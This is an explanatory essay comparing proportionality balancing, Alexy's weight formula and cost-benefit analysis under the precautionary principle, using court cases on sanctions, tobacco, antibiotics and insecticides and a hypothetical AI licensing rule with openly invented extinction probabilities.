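# Proportionality balancing and cost-benefit analysis when harm is irreversible

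## Two ways to judge whether a precaution is worth its burden

A precaution is a step taken to make a harm less likely or less severe. Governments often impose precautions on other people, such as when they ban pesticides, license reactors or freeze bank accounts. Each of these rules burdens somebody, so someone has to judge whether the protection is worth the burden. Courts in most constitutional democracies use the proportionality test, which ends with weighing a measure's burden against the importance of its aim, in words rather than numbers. Regulators often use cost-benefit analysis instead, expressing both sides in money and comparing the totals. The precautionary principle is a separate family of rules about when a government may or must act before scientists have settled how dangerous something is.

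Courts and agencies that use these methods can usually correct their mistakes. A court that wrongly upholds a rule can depart from its decision later, and an agency that underestimates a pollutant's harm can tighten the limit. It is much less clear how either method should work when nobody can undo the harm, as in the extreme case of human extinction.

### The four steps of the proportionality test

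Judges developed the proportionality test case by case, starting in Germany. In *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008) trace its spread across Europe, to Canada, South Africa and Israel, and into the law of the European Union and the World Trade Organization. They find that by the end of the 1990s, virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted the test's main elements, with the United States as a partial exception.

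The test begins once a claimant has shown that a government measure interferes with a right, such as the right to property or to free expression. The court then works through four questions:

1. Legitimate aim: is the purpose of the measure important enough to justify limiting a right at all?
2. Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to that purpose?
3. Necessity: could the government have used something less intrusive?
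4. Strict-sense balance: does the importance of the aim justify the burden that remains?

The UK Supreme Court applied a test of this form in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), where ministers had used sanctions on Russia to freeze a businessman's assets and detain a company's yacht. Some courts leave out one of the four questions. The European Union's courts and the European Court of Human Rights normally omit the legitimate-aim question, as Stone Sweet and Mathews note. British judges for a time used a list without the final balancing step. They added it, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), because their list came from a Canadian judgment, *R v Oakes* (1986), which had included a balance between society's interests and those of individuals and groups.

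Only the strict-sense balance compares burden with benefit. This is easy to miss, because "necessity" sounds like a kind of weighing. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, explains why it isn't. German law once required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting examination. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the requirement down as unsuitable, since the examination did nothing to promote the proper practice of falconry. Falconers gained and nobody lost. In another case the government had banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice, in case shoppers took them for chocolate. That ban failed on necessity, because a label would have protected shoppers just as well. Again one side gained at no expense to the other, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Suitability and necessity, in other words, only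 strip out costs that nobody needed to bear. When protecting one person really does cost another something, they have nothing more to contribute and the balancing has to start. (Alexy has also written the balance as an arithmetical ratio, the weight formula.)

Some lawyers doubt that the balance adds anything. The Canadian constitutional scholar Peter Hogg called it redundant, arguing that the effects could not be out of proportion if the aim was important enough to override a right and the government had chosen the least intrusive way of reaching it. Hogg could not find a case that the balance had decided, but the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009) is one. Alberta had begun to require a photograph of every licensed driver to guard against identity theft. The Hutterites of Wilson Colony, who live and work communally, believed that the Second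 Commandment forbade them to have their photographs taken. The province offered compromises, but the colony could accept none of them because they all put a photograph in the province's database.

The necessity test could not settle a dispute like that, because no alternative served the province's purpose and also spared the colony's belief. Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the majority, replied to Hogg that the earlier questions all concern the law's purpose, and that judges take full account of the harm to the people affected only at the last one. The judges then split four to three. The majority thought that exemptions would weaken the licensing system, and that the colony could arrange other transport at a cost nobody had shown to be prohibitive. Justice Abella, dissenting, pointed out that an exemption had existed for 29 years without evidence of damage to the system, and that more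 than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so no picture in the database. In her view, photographs of some 250 more people would add very little security, while the harm to the colony's way of life was severe. The last step is hard to call redundant when judges with the same record disagree this sharply about it.

The case also shows that an alternative counts at the necessity stage only if it still achieves the government's aim in a real and substantial way. This limit matters for any safety rule. The majority in the Supreme Court of Canada did not require an exact match, and Justice LeBel, also dissenting, would have accepted alternatives that gave up part of the aim. But on the majority's approach, a much less burdensome rule does not count if it leaves much more danger in place. The court then decides in the strict-sense balance whether the extra safety is worth the extra burden.

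Courts usually take into account how whoever made the original decision struck that balance. In the sanctions appeals, the UK Supreme Court held that judges must assess proportionality themselves, but that ministers keep a margin of judgement on national security and foreign policy. Lawyers call this deference, which means that the court leaves a judgement to the regulator unless that judgement is clearly wrong.

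### Cost-benefit analysis in one line

Under cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is worth its burden if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. To calculate an expected benefit or cost, the analyst multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A 1 in 100 chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage is an expected loss of $500,000, so a wall that would prevent the flood is worth building if it costs less than that. To include deaths, regulators use the value of a statistical life, a price on preventing one expected death that they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks.

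Cost-benefit analysis differs from strict-sense balancing in more than its use of money. A court starts from the right of the person who complained and may barely consider costs that affect nobody's rights. An analyst counts costs to everyone and gives a dollar lost through an interference with a right the same weight as any other dollar. A court's finding that a measure is proportionate also means only that the government may adopt it, while an analyst's finding that benefits exceed costs is a reason for the government to do so.

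### Precaution in the Rio wording

Both methods require some view of how dangerous something is, but the science is often unfinished. The best-known response is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

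This commitment is weaker than people sometimes assume, because it only rules out unsettled science as an excuse for delay. A government that holds back because a measure is too expensive is not using that excuse. The words "cost-effective" also make costs relevant, although it isn't obvious how far. Economists usually call a measure cost-effective when it is the cheapest way to reach a given result, which leaves open whether the result is worth having. The United Nations climate convention has similar wording, with an added clause about securing global benefits at the lowest possible cost. The Rio version of precaution is therefore compatible with weighing costs, and mostly governs what counts as enough evidence to begin. Other versions demand more, including some designed for catastrophes.

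### Two senses of "irreversible"

The Rio Declaration does not define "irreversible". In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) begins by noting that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon will never get the afternoon back. A loss can be permanent without being important, as when a wisdom tooth is pulled. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. People can restore a felled forest if they spend enough, so the useful question is often how much it would cost to reverse the damage, though some damage cannot be reversed at any price. Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two more specific ideas in mind.

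One concern about irreversible harm is the loss of flexibility. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher give the example of authorities who must decide whether to open an old redwood forest to loggers without knowing how much people will value it in future. If they keep the forest standing, they can still fell it later, but they can't undo felling it now. When better information is on its way, it makes sense to pay something extra to keep the choice open, and Sunstein calls this amount an "irreversibility premium". But precautions can be irreversible as well. A power company that invests in cutting its emissions can't recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. Some economists have argued for this reason that we should spend less on climate policy while evidence is still being gathered. Concern for flexibility alone therefore doesn't settle whether to take a precaution,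 though Sunstein thinks the losses from climate change justify the investment.

The other idea is the loss of something unique. If tigers die out, describing the loss as a sum of money misses the point, because people do not value tigers in the way they value money, and nothing else would replace them. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when there is no common measure for comparing them. Sunstein notes that unique things are not infinitely valuable and that people constantly trade such goods against money, as when parents take some precautions for their children and skip others. This sense of irreversibility therefore yields no formula, but it requires whoever makes the trade to notice what kind of thing they are giving up. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both ideas to public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics, and holds that they fit different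 problems. The earlier paper links flexibility to climate change and uniqueness to endangered species.

Human extinction fits both ideas, because it would close every later choice at once and destroy something that has no substitute. Neither idea quite captures that it would also leave no one to learn from the mistake, or to pay or receive compensation. If the authorities fell the redwoods and regret it, they can spare the next forest. Safety regulation has always relied on this kind of learning: something goes wrong, people investigate, and the rules change.

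This does not show that every precaution against extinction is worth taking. If people die because a safety rule delayed a medicine, their deaths are irreversible too. But others would still be alive to count those deaths and repeal the rule, whereas extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The flood wall calculation worked because the example included a probability. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some situations do not provide one. In what is now standard terminology, people face risk when they can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and Knightian uncertainty when they can name the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. A car insurer with decades of claims data faces risk. Someone who wonders whether two particular countries will be at war in forty years faces something much closer to uncertainty.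 Many cases fall in between, where an expert might defend "more than 1% and less than 20%" but refuse to be more precise.

Humans have never gone extinct, so the probability of extinction cannot be estimated from past frequencies. Estimates have to come from models, analogies and expert judgement, and people disagree about whether such numbers count as probabilities.

Without a probability, an analyst cannot multiply the harm by its likelihood, as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires. A court assessing proportionality can still describe a danger as grave and a burden as heavy, but its judgment also depends on probability. In the Hutterite case, the Supreme Court of Canada weighed the harm to the colony against the *likely* benefits of the law, and "likely" is a claim about probability even without a figure.

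### The licensing example

It is easier to compare the methods on a single case. Suppose a legislature that governs 400 million people considers a licensing rule for artificial intelligence. Developers of the most powerful AI models would have to pass safety tests before training them. The facts are these:

| Feature of the rule | Figure |
|---|---|
| People under the legislature's authority | 400 million |
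| Cost of the rule over ten years | $100 billion |
| Chance of human extinction in those ten years without the rule | 10 in 10,000 |
| Chance of human extinction in those ten years with the rule | 9 in 10,000 |

All of these numbers are invented and are used only to apply each method to the same facts. They are not a forecast of the danger from AI or a description of any actual bill.

The rule removes only a tenth of the danger, so nobody can defend it as the measure that saves humanity. The table's probabilities are treated as known, which makes this a case of risk. If the last two rows were replaced with "unknown", the same rule would be a case of Knightian uncertainty. The first row also involves a choice, because the legislature answers to 400 million people but an extinction would kill everyone else too. Whoever applies a method to the rule has to decide whether those other deaths count.

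## How strict-sense balancing weighs burden against protection

Suppose a developer of AI models challenges the licensing rule in court as an interference with its freedom to do business. The court accepts that preventing extinction is a legitimate aim, that the safety tests would help, and that no milder rule would help as much. It still has to decide whether preventing extinction justifies the burden the rule places on the developer.

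Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, sums up that decision in a "Law of Balancing": the more a measure sets back one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Here, a principle is a norm that requires the state to realise something, such as public health or free expression, as far as the facts and the competing principles allow. A court applies the law in three stages, assessing how badly the measure sets back the first principle, how important it is to satisfy the second, and whether that importance justifies the setback.

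### The tobacco warnings

Alexy's opening example is *Warnhinweise für Tabakerzeugnisse* (1997), in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld mandatory health warnings on cigarette packets. Every packet had to carry a general warning on one side and, on the other, a warning either that smoking causes cancer or that it causes heart and vascular disease. Each warning had to fill at least 4% of its side. Five tobacco companies complained that the state was making them spread an opinion they rejected. The court replied that the packets visibly attributed the warnings to the European Community's health ministers, and that the case therefore concerned the companies' freedom to practise their occupation, not their freedom of speech.

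At the first stage, the burden was light. The companies could go on advertising and selling cigarettes, and the warnings only reminded buyers of medical facts. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious burden. At the second stage, the reasons for the warnings were weighty, since smoking killed more people than road accidents, AIDS, alcohol, illegal drugs, murder and suicide together. This made the third stage easy, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the warnings "obviously" stayed within what the state could reasonably demand.

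Alexy argues that a court can compare the loss of space on a cigarette packet with harm to people's health, though they differ in kind, because it compares how much each matters under the constitution. It rates both as light, moderate or serious on a single scale.

The court, however, weighed the whole danger of smoking, although the warnings could remove only part of it, and perhaps not much. German cigarette consumption had risen by about 3% in 1994, to 131.1 billion, even though packets already carried general warnings. The court dealt with this under suitability, where it accepted the legislature's view that warnings could prevent an even larger rise. Alexy defines the importance of an aim as the harm that would follow if the state omitted the measure. Here, that is only the harm from the smoking that the warnings would prevent. The difference between this harm and the whole danger hardly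 mattered because the burden was so light. It matters much more for the licensing rule, which is expensive and removes only a tenth of the danger.

### The weight formula

Alexy also puts the balance into arithmetic. A court gives each side three grades, multiplies them, and compares the two products:

**Result = (intensity × abstract weight × reliability, for the burden) ÷ (intensity × abstract weight × reliability, for the protection)**

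If the result is above 1, the burdened right prevails and the measure is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, the measure stands.

| Factor | What the court grades | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How badly the principle would suffer in this case | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Abstract weight | How much the principle matters apart from any case | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Reliability | How good the evidence for the setback is | Reliable 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |

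Abstract weights are often equal, in which case they cancel out. But they can differ; for example, Alexy says the right to life weighs more than the general freedom to act as one likes.

Each grade of intensity is worth double the one before, because Alexy thinks a right's power to resist grows faster than the interference with it. If someone received a life sentence for throwing a cigar stub into the street, the prisoner's freedom would outweigh the case for the punishment by 256 to 1 on a longer version of the scale, with nine grades from 1 to 256. If the grades ran from 1 to 9 and the court subtracted one grade from the other, freedom would lead by only 8. The numbers are illustrative, since judges argue about whether something is "serious". Alexy rules out a continuous scale from 0 to 1 because legal argument can't support such fine distinctions.

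The reliability factor comes from a second law, the epistemic law of balancing, under which the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its premises must be. The same German court's decision on cannabis illustrates this. Nobody doubted that a criminal ban restricted people's liberty, so the evidence for the burden scored 1. The legislature's belief that the ban was necessary to protect public health was uncertain, and the court called it only "maintainable", the middle grade, which scores 1/2. Even if the threat to health was serious, the protection could therefore score no more than 4 × 1/2 = 2. Because the court upheld the ban, Alexy infers that it considered the interference with liberty moderate at most, since a serious interference would have scored 4 and outweighed the protection.

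The burden of a precaution, such as a safety rule, is usually certain, while the harm it guards against may never happen. The court then counts the burden in full but discounts the protection.

### What happens in a tie

In the cannabis case both sides came to 2, and the ban survived. Ties like this are common on a three-grade scale. If abstract weights and reliability are equal on both sides, three of the nine possible pairs of intensities are ties.

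Borowski explains in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that when the two sides weigh the same, neither interfering nor refraining violates the constitution, so the choice belongs to parliament and the court has no ground to overturn it. For example, a limit on the nitrogen oxide that coal power stations may emit forces operators to pay for filters but still lets some pollution through. If both setbacks are moderate and both principles weigh the same, the constitution requires neither a looser limit nor a stricter one. This differs from deference because the court has done its own weighing and found the sides equal.

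Ties favour the government because courts ask whether a measure is disproportionate, and a measure whose burden equals its benefit is not. Borowski points out that the structure of balancing does not require this rule. A legal system could instead resolve ties in favour of the person whose right is at stake, in which case the cannabis ban would have been struck down.

### The licensing rule on three grades

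The rule's $100 billion burden is certain, which counts as 1. If the abstract weights are equal and the court grades the burden as serious, which counts as 4, the burden scores 4 × 1 = 4.

Extinction clearly counts as serious, but the formula has no separate variable for its low probability. The closest factor is reliability, which Alexy used in the cannabis case to grade the legislature's assumption that the ban was necessary to avoid the danger. The matching assumption here is that humanity will die out unless the legislature passes the rule. On the invented figures, the rule prevents extinction only once in 10,000 times, so a court could at most find the assumption not evidently false. The protection therefore scores 4 × 1/4 = 1. The burden outweighs it by 4 to 1, so the rule fails.

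If life instead has an abstract weight of 4 and the freedom to do business a weight of 1, the protection scores 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4. The burden still scores 4, so the two tie and the legislature may keep its rule.

Other grades are defensible too. A licence that developers can obtain by passing tests looks less like a ban on tobacco than like the filters in Borowski's power stations, which he grades as a moderate burden. The evidence might also be better than the lowest grade. With equal abstract weights and a serious harm, the verdicts are as follows, with the burden's score first:

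| Burden | Evidence of harm reliable | Evidence plausible | Evidence not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 4 v 4: tie | 4 v 2: fails | 4 v 1: fails |
| Moderate | 2 v 4: stands | 2 v 2: tie | 2 v 1: fails |
| Light | 1 v 4: stands | 1 v 2: stands | 1 v 1: tie |

If life weighs four times as much as business, every protection score in the table quadruples. The rule then ties in the top right-hand corner and stands everywhere else, so it can't fail. A legislature could close any industry to avert a serious danger to life, on any evidence that a court couldn't dismiss outright. That seems too generous, but the result depends on putting business freedom at the bottom of the scale. Borowski puts occupational freedom in the middle, and with a weight of 2 a serious burden scores 8 against 4 for protection, so the rule fails again.

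The verdict also depends on how the court words the assumption it is grading. Suppose it grades the claim that the rule lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The example treats that figure as known, so the claim is reliable and the protection scores 4 even with equal abstract weights. A rule that failed by 4 to 1 now ties. *Principios formales* (Alexy 2014) gives this reading some support, because it describes reliability as a matter of what we know about things and not of the things themselves. Someone who knows that a chance is exactly 1 in 10,000 doesn't lack knowledge. But on this reading the small size of the chance no longer affects the result unless the court lowers the intensity of the harm to allow for it, and the formula doesn't specify how much to lower it.

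All these verdicts depend on the assumption that a grave enough harm can make up for weak evidence. Duarte (2026) rejects it in *Una vez más*, treating the two laws of balancing as separate limits that a measure must respect. The gain to one principle and the certainty of the premises must each be at least as great as the loss to the other principle. His example is a rule that stops television stations from identifying people who have served their sentences. If press freedom loses 32 on the nine-grade scale and the certainty is only 16, the rule is disproportionate however much it protects those people.

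On this view, the licensing rule fails whenever the burden is serious and the evidence is of the lowest grade, even if life is given extra weight. The wording of the epistemic law supports Duarte, since it ties the certainty required to the weight of the interference and leaves out what the interference might prevent. The drawback is that a government could never take a heavily burdensome precaution while the evidence was still thin, even against the worst danger imaginable, whereas a single formula sometimes allows it.

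### A range of 64 to 1

With three grades, the highest score one side can get is 4 × 4 × 1 = 16, and the lowest is 1 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/4. Everything a court might want to weigh therefore has to fit within a range where the highest score is only 64 times the lowest.

This scale is far too narrow for extinction. An explosion that kills a thousand people is serious and gets an intensity of 4. The death of all eight billion people now alive also gets 4, although it is eight million times as many deaths. The burden side has the same problem, because the court would presumably have called the licensing rule's burden serious if the rule had cost $10 trillion.

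Strict-sense balancing also handles small probabilities poorly. If the rule in the example lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000, the public would get a hundred-thousandth of the protection for the same $100 billion. But the protection's score would not change, because "not evidently false" is already the lowest grade of evidence. If life weighs 4 and business 1, the result would still be a tie, and the legislature could still impose the rule.

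A court could avoid this by declaring a one-in-a-billion fear evidently false and ignoring it. The protection would then drop straight from 1/4 of its full score to zero, and the formula has no rule for where that drop should occur. Borowski says that such a sharp threshold may suit some areas, such as criminal law, but finds a gradual discount plausible when a court weighs individual rights against collective goods.

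The later version of Alexy's formula has a somewhat wider range because it divides reliability into two factors, one for factual premises and one for normative premises, meaning those about what the law or morality requires. If both are at the lowest grade, their combined value is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which he says almost completely removes the force of even the strongest reasons. This doesn't help much here because the doubt about the licensing rule is factual. Hardly anyone doubts that a constitution should protect people from being killed, so the lowest combined value is still 1/4.

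Another way to make extinction count for more is to add up the weights of several principles on the same side of the balance, which Borowski notes is possible. Extinction would end property, culture and self-government as well as life, while an explosion that kills a thousand people would not. But the total would grow with the number of principles rather than the number of people. A court may also add the principles only to the extent that they do not overlap, and these losses overlap a great deal because they all result from everyone's death.

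Coarse grades have some merit. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. If regulators simply multiply the two, an extremely severe but improbable harm can count as a minimal risk. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the Act as putting severity first and considering probability only for harms that are already severe enough. They favour ranked grades for measuring severity, citing Alexy among others, because some of the things the Act protects, such as democracy, cannot sensibly be priced in euros.

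The estimated probability of an unprecedented event depends on the method used. Someone who only counts past cases may put it at zero, while someone who starts from a prior estimate will get a higher figure. The estimate also depends on which event is chosen. The chance that one conversation with an AI system does harm may be tiny even when the chance that some conversation does harm this year is high. A court that refuses to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a billion at least avoids relying on numbers that nobody can check.

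That defence is fair under Knightian uncertainty, but it is weaker in the licensing example, where the probabilities are known and the court still has no way to use them. It also does not excuse the other half of the problem, because a court can tell that eight billion deaths are more than a thousand without a forecast.

### Nine grades instead of three

Alexy allows a finer scale where a case can support one. It splits each of the three grades into three, so a burden may be at the bottom, middle or top of "moderate", for example. The values double from 1 for the most trivial interference to 256 for a very serious one. Duarte prefers this scale to the simple one. For reliability, Borowski gives matching values that halve from 1 to 1/256. Ties are rarer on the finer scale, making up 9 of the 81 possible pairs when the two sides can differ only in intensity.

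One side can now score anything from 1/256 to 65,536, so the highest score is nearly 17 million times the lowest. But the score is the product of three factors, each with a highest value only 256 times its lowest, and the number of deaths affects only one of them. If a court grades a thousand deaths one step below the top, at 128, extinction at 256 counts for just twice as much.

Even that may be optimistic, because much smaller harms already reach the top grade. The life sentence for the cigar stub scores 256, though it falls on one person. Alexy also describes a satirical magazine's calling a paraplegic army officer a "cripple" as a very serious or even extraordinarily serious violation of the officer's rights. These are reasonable judgements about what the state or a magazine may do to an individual, but they leave no higher grade for harms that could affect everybody.

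Very small probabilities also still get the lowest grade. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is well below 1/256, so it gets the same grade as a chance of one in a billion.

The licensing rule's fate becomes, if anything, harder to defend. Put the burden at the lower end of "serious", which scores 64, and the evidence at the bottom. With equal abstract weights, the protection scores 256 × 1/256 = 1, and the rule loses by 64 to 1. If life has the maximum abstract weight of 256, the protection rises to 256. The outcome then turns on the abstract weight of business freedom:

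| Abstract weight of business freedom | Burden v protection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of "light" (2) | 128 v 256 | Stands |
| Top of "light" (4) | 256 v 256 | Tie |
| Bottom of "moderate" (8) | 512 v 256 | Fails |
| Middle of "moderate" (16), as in Borowski's example | 1,024 v 256 | Fails |

After hearing evidence about AI for years, a court might still not know which of these rows is right. Critics who think balancing is arbitrary would emphasize this.

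Adding still more grades would widen the range of weights. If each of the nine grades were split into three again, the top value of the resulting 27 would be about 67 million times the bottom one. A court could then give extinction eight million times the weight of a thousand deaths, though a chance of one in a billion would still fall outside the scale's range. Alexy considers such a scale and rejects it because no one could say what "seriously slightly moderate" means. Judges have to justify the grades they give, which requires understanding them.

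## How courts review precautionary bans

Alexy's formula could uphold the licensing rule, strike it down or produce a tie, depending on grades that reasonable people would choose differently. In practice, a court has to rely on someone's grades. When a firm challenges a precautionary ban in the European Union, the judges mostly accept the judgement of the institution that imposed it and check how the institution reached that judgement.

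Firms bring these cases to the General Court in Luxembourg, called the Court of First Instance until 2009. It can annul a measure, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Much of the General Court's approach to precaution goes back to its decision in *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Unión Europea* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed.

### The ban on virginiamycin

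For many years farmers had mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed so that animals would reach slaughter weight sooner and on less food. One of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, was produced only by Pfizer. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class that also includes a medicine for people whose infections resist other drugs. Some scientists feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to virginiamycin, and therefore to the related medicine, and that the resistance would reach humans through meat. Denmark banned virginiamycin first. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned it and three other antibiotics from feed throughout the European Union.

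The Council did not deny that the evidence had gaps. In one laboratory study, *Enterococcus faecium* gut bacteria had passed resistance genes to each other, but the researchers had used the same strain as donor and recipient, which makes a transfer more likely. A study on live rats also suggested that resistance could transfer, but laboratory rats lack the gut flora of animals in natural conditions. Researchers had also found resistant bacteria in meat and in the gut of a Dutch farmer, but could not prove that the bacteria came from animals. Pfizer pointed out that in more than thirty years of use, nobody had recorded a patient infected with resistant *E. faecium* of animal origin.

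The Union's own scientific committee on animal nutrition sided with Pfizer. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the committee saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought a full risk assessment had to wait for data on how much resistance passes from livestock to people. It expected no harm while scientists gathered those data, and very probably none in the years just after.

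At the hearing, the judges asked Pfizer what proof would justify a ban. Pfizer answered that a ban would require the first infection, or the first proof that resistant bacteria had colonised a person or passed on their resistance. The court thought this misread the precautionary principle, which exists to prevent the first infection and would have no purpose if authorities had to wait for one.

Some of the proof that Pfizer wanted was also almost impossible to get. *E. faecium* lives almost everywhere, so experts on both sides agreed that they could hardly ever trace a given bacterium to its source. One of them told the court that you cannot observe two bacteria exchanging genes. Requiring regulators to wait for proof of a danger like this can prevent them from ever acting.

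Without deciding which scientists were right, the court held that the Council had a sufficient scientific basis for finding a risk, and that contrary evidence was not enough to show that it had exceeded its powers. The Health Council of the Netherlands and a committee of the British House of Lords had also favoured phasing out or withdrawing antibiotics like virginiamycin from feed.

Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully and that streptogramins were little used. The court replied, in a passage Segnana quotes, that resistance is "a virtually irreversible phenomenon" with long-term effects on public health. The institutions could therefore protect a medicine that few patients yet needed. The reasoning resembles the argument for sparing the redwoods, because the Council was keeping open an option whose value it did not yet know.

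### The "manifestly inappropriate" standard

Pfizer also argued that the ban was disproportionate. The court set out a version of the usual test but said it would apply the test lightly. The treaties give the Union's legislature political responsibility for agriculture, so a court may strike down an agricultural measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. The Court of First Instance repeated this standard the same day in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics.

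Under this strong form of deference, judges who would themselves have left virginiamycin on the market must still uphold the ban unless the decision to impose it was plainly wrong. The reason is partly democratic and partly practical. The court says that institutions need broad discretion to make complex technical assessments, and this practical reason would apply at least as strongly to AI models as to animal feed.

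The court read "manifestly inappropriate" more broadly than its literal meaning, which compares the measure only with its objective and so sounds more like the suitability question than the strict-sense balance. The court asked separately whether milder measures were available, whether the ban's disadvantages were excessive in relation to its aim, and whether a cost-benefit analysis showed them to be excessive compared with taking no action.

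The court considered cost-benefit analysis because Pfizer had complained of errors in the Council's analysis. It described such an analysis as a comparison of the costs and benefits to society of the proposed action with those of doing nothing. The Council accepted that it had to make one. The court then stated in paragraph 410 that cost-benefit analysis is a specific expression of the principle of proportionality in cases that involve managing risks.

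That sentence seems to merge the two methods, but the judgment describes cost-benefit analysis without mentioning money or a price for a reduced risk of death, so its description covers almost any orderly comparison of pros and cons. The economist's version is much more specific and might produce a verdict that a court weighing pros and cons in words would not reach. The article *Precaution, Proportionality, and Cost/Benefit Analysis* (2017) is subtitled "False Analogies", which seems a better description of how the methods relate.

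Pfizer's main objection to the ban's suitability was that doctors caused most of the resistance in humans by prescribing too many antibiotics. The court replied that better prescribing could complement the ban but not replace it. A measure can be suitable even if other measures would also help.

Two industry federations cited reports from Sweden and Finland, which had already banned such additives, to argue that farmers would use more antibiotics to treat sick animals and that some would turn to unauthorised products. If so, the ban would increase the resistance it was supposed to prevent. Such an objection is serious for any precaution because it puts the same kind of harm on both sides of the balance, so giving health priority over money cannot resolve it.

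The Court of First Instance rejected Pfizer's challenge to the ban on antibiotic additives. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the ban was not disproportionate to the aim of protecting human health, despite uncertainty about the link between the additives and human health. Three years earlier, the court's president (1999) had refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, ruling that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health. If public health always outranks economic interests, a court does not have to ask how much health a ban protects or what it costs.

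### What the judges do check

Regulators still may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or aim for zero risk. Before they act, they must obtain from independent experts as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and they must examine the evidence carefully and impartially. Segnana notes that if they reject the opinion of their own scientific committee, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific level as that opinion.

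Courts can relax these conditions. The Council banned bacitracin zinc without an opinion on it from the scientific committee. The Court of First Instance said that institutions may skip that step only in exceptional circumstances, but it upheld the ban because the institutions already knew enough about related antibiotics.

Scientists estimate the danger, and political institutions decide how much is too much by setting what the court calls the "critical probability threshold" and the severity of harm that society will not accept. Segnana approves of this division of roles because scientific advisers have no democratic mandate. Applied to the licensing rule, it would let the legislature declare a 10 in 10,000 chance of extinction intolerable, and a court would have little ground to disagree.

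The rule against basing bans on hypothetical risks would be a bigger obstacle if the probabilities were unknown. A developer would argue that nobody has ever observed a human extinction and that the legislature was acting on conjecture. The legislature could cite *Pfizer*, where the Council did not have to wait for a first case of harm. But the Council had evidence for separate steps on the way from feed to patient, and Pfizer conceded that each step was possible. A legislature worried about AI would probably need similar evidence, such as experiments showing that models can acquire a dangerous ability or evade a particular safeguard, because merely arguing that catastrophe is conceivable would not be enough.

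### The Commission's 2000 communication

While *Pfizer* was pending, the European Commission, which proposes most Union legislation, published its own guidance, the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It opens with the dilemma of balancing the freedom and rights of individuals and industry against the need to reduce risks. The Communication is not legislation, but the Union's courts can check whether an institution has followed its own published guidelines.

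Under the communication, a precautionary measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures. Regulators should base it on an examination of the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review it as the science develops. They may sometimes require a producer to show that a product is safe, but EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the Union's official summary, stresses that they must decide this case by case.

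The requirement that a measure be "proportionate to the chosen level of protection" is less demanding than it sounds. The regulator first chooses how much protection it wants, and the measure then has to fit that choice, unlike in strict-sense balancing. A regulator that chooses to tolerate almost no risk can therefore justify a drastic ban, even if that choice was a poor one.

Regulators therefore have to decide whether the protection is worthwhile when they examine its benefits and costs. The communication says that they should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and possible, but cannot limit the examination to that analysis. They may also consider how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it. A society may be willing to pay more to protect priorities such as health or the environment, and public health should carry greater weight than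 economic considerations.

The communication does not specify how much more weight health should receive. Two regulators could both comply if one counted health at twice its monetary value and the other at a thousand times, but they would disagree about many bans.

The communication's wording also fits a small chance of catastrophe less well than it fits pollutants and pesticides, because it calls for a comparison of the "most likely" consequences of action and inaction. If the legislature in the licensing example does nothing for ten years, humanity has a 9,990 in 10,000 chance of surviving, so survival is by far the most likely consequence. Read literally, the comparison would set $100 billion against nothing. A regulator could sensibly read the phrase more loosely, because precaution would make little sense if only probable harms counted.

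### Bayer and BASF

Two General Court judgments of 17 May 2018 show how much examination is enough. Both concerned insecticides that the Commission had restricted in 2013 to protect bees.

The first case was about three neonicotinoids, which farmers used mainly to treat seeds. After losses of bee colonies, the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority to reassess them. The agency found high acute risks to bees on several crops from dust during sowing, residues in nectar and pollen, and drops of fluid on young maize plants. It also found large gaps in the data. The Commission then banned most uses on around 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers. Bayer and Syngenta asked the General Court to annul the restrictions, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. The court rejected all their claims in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018).

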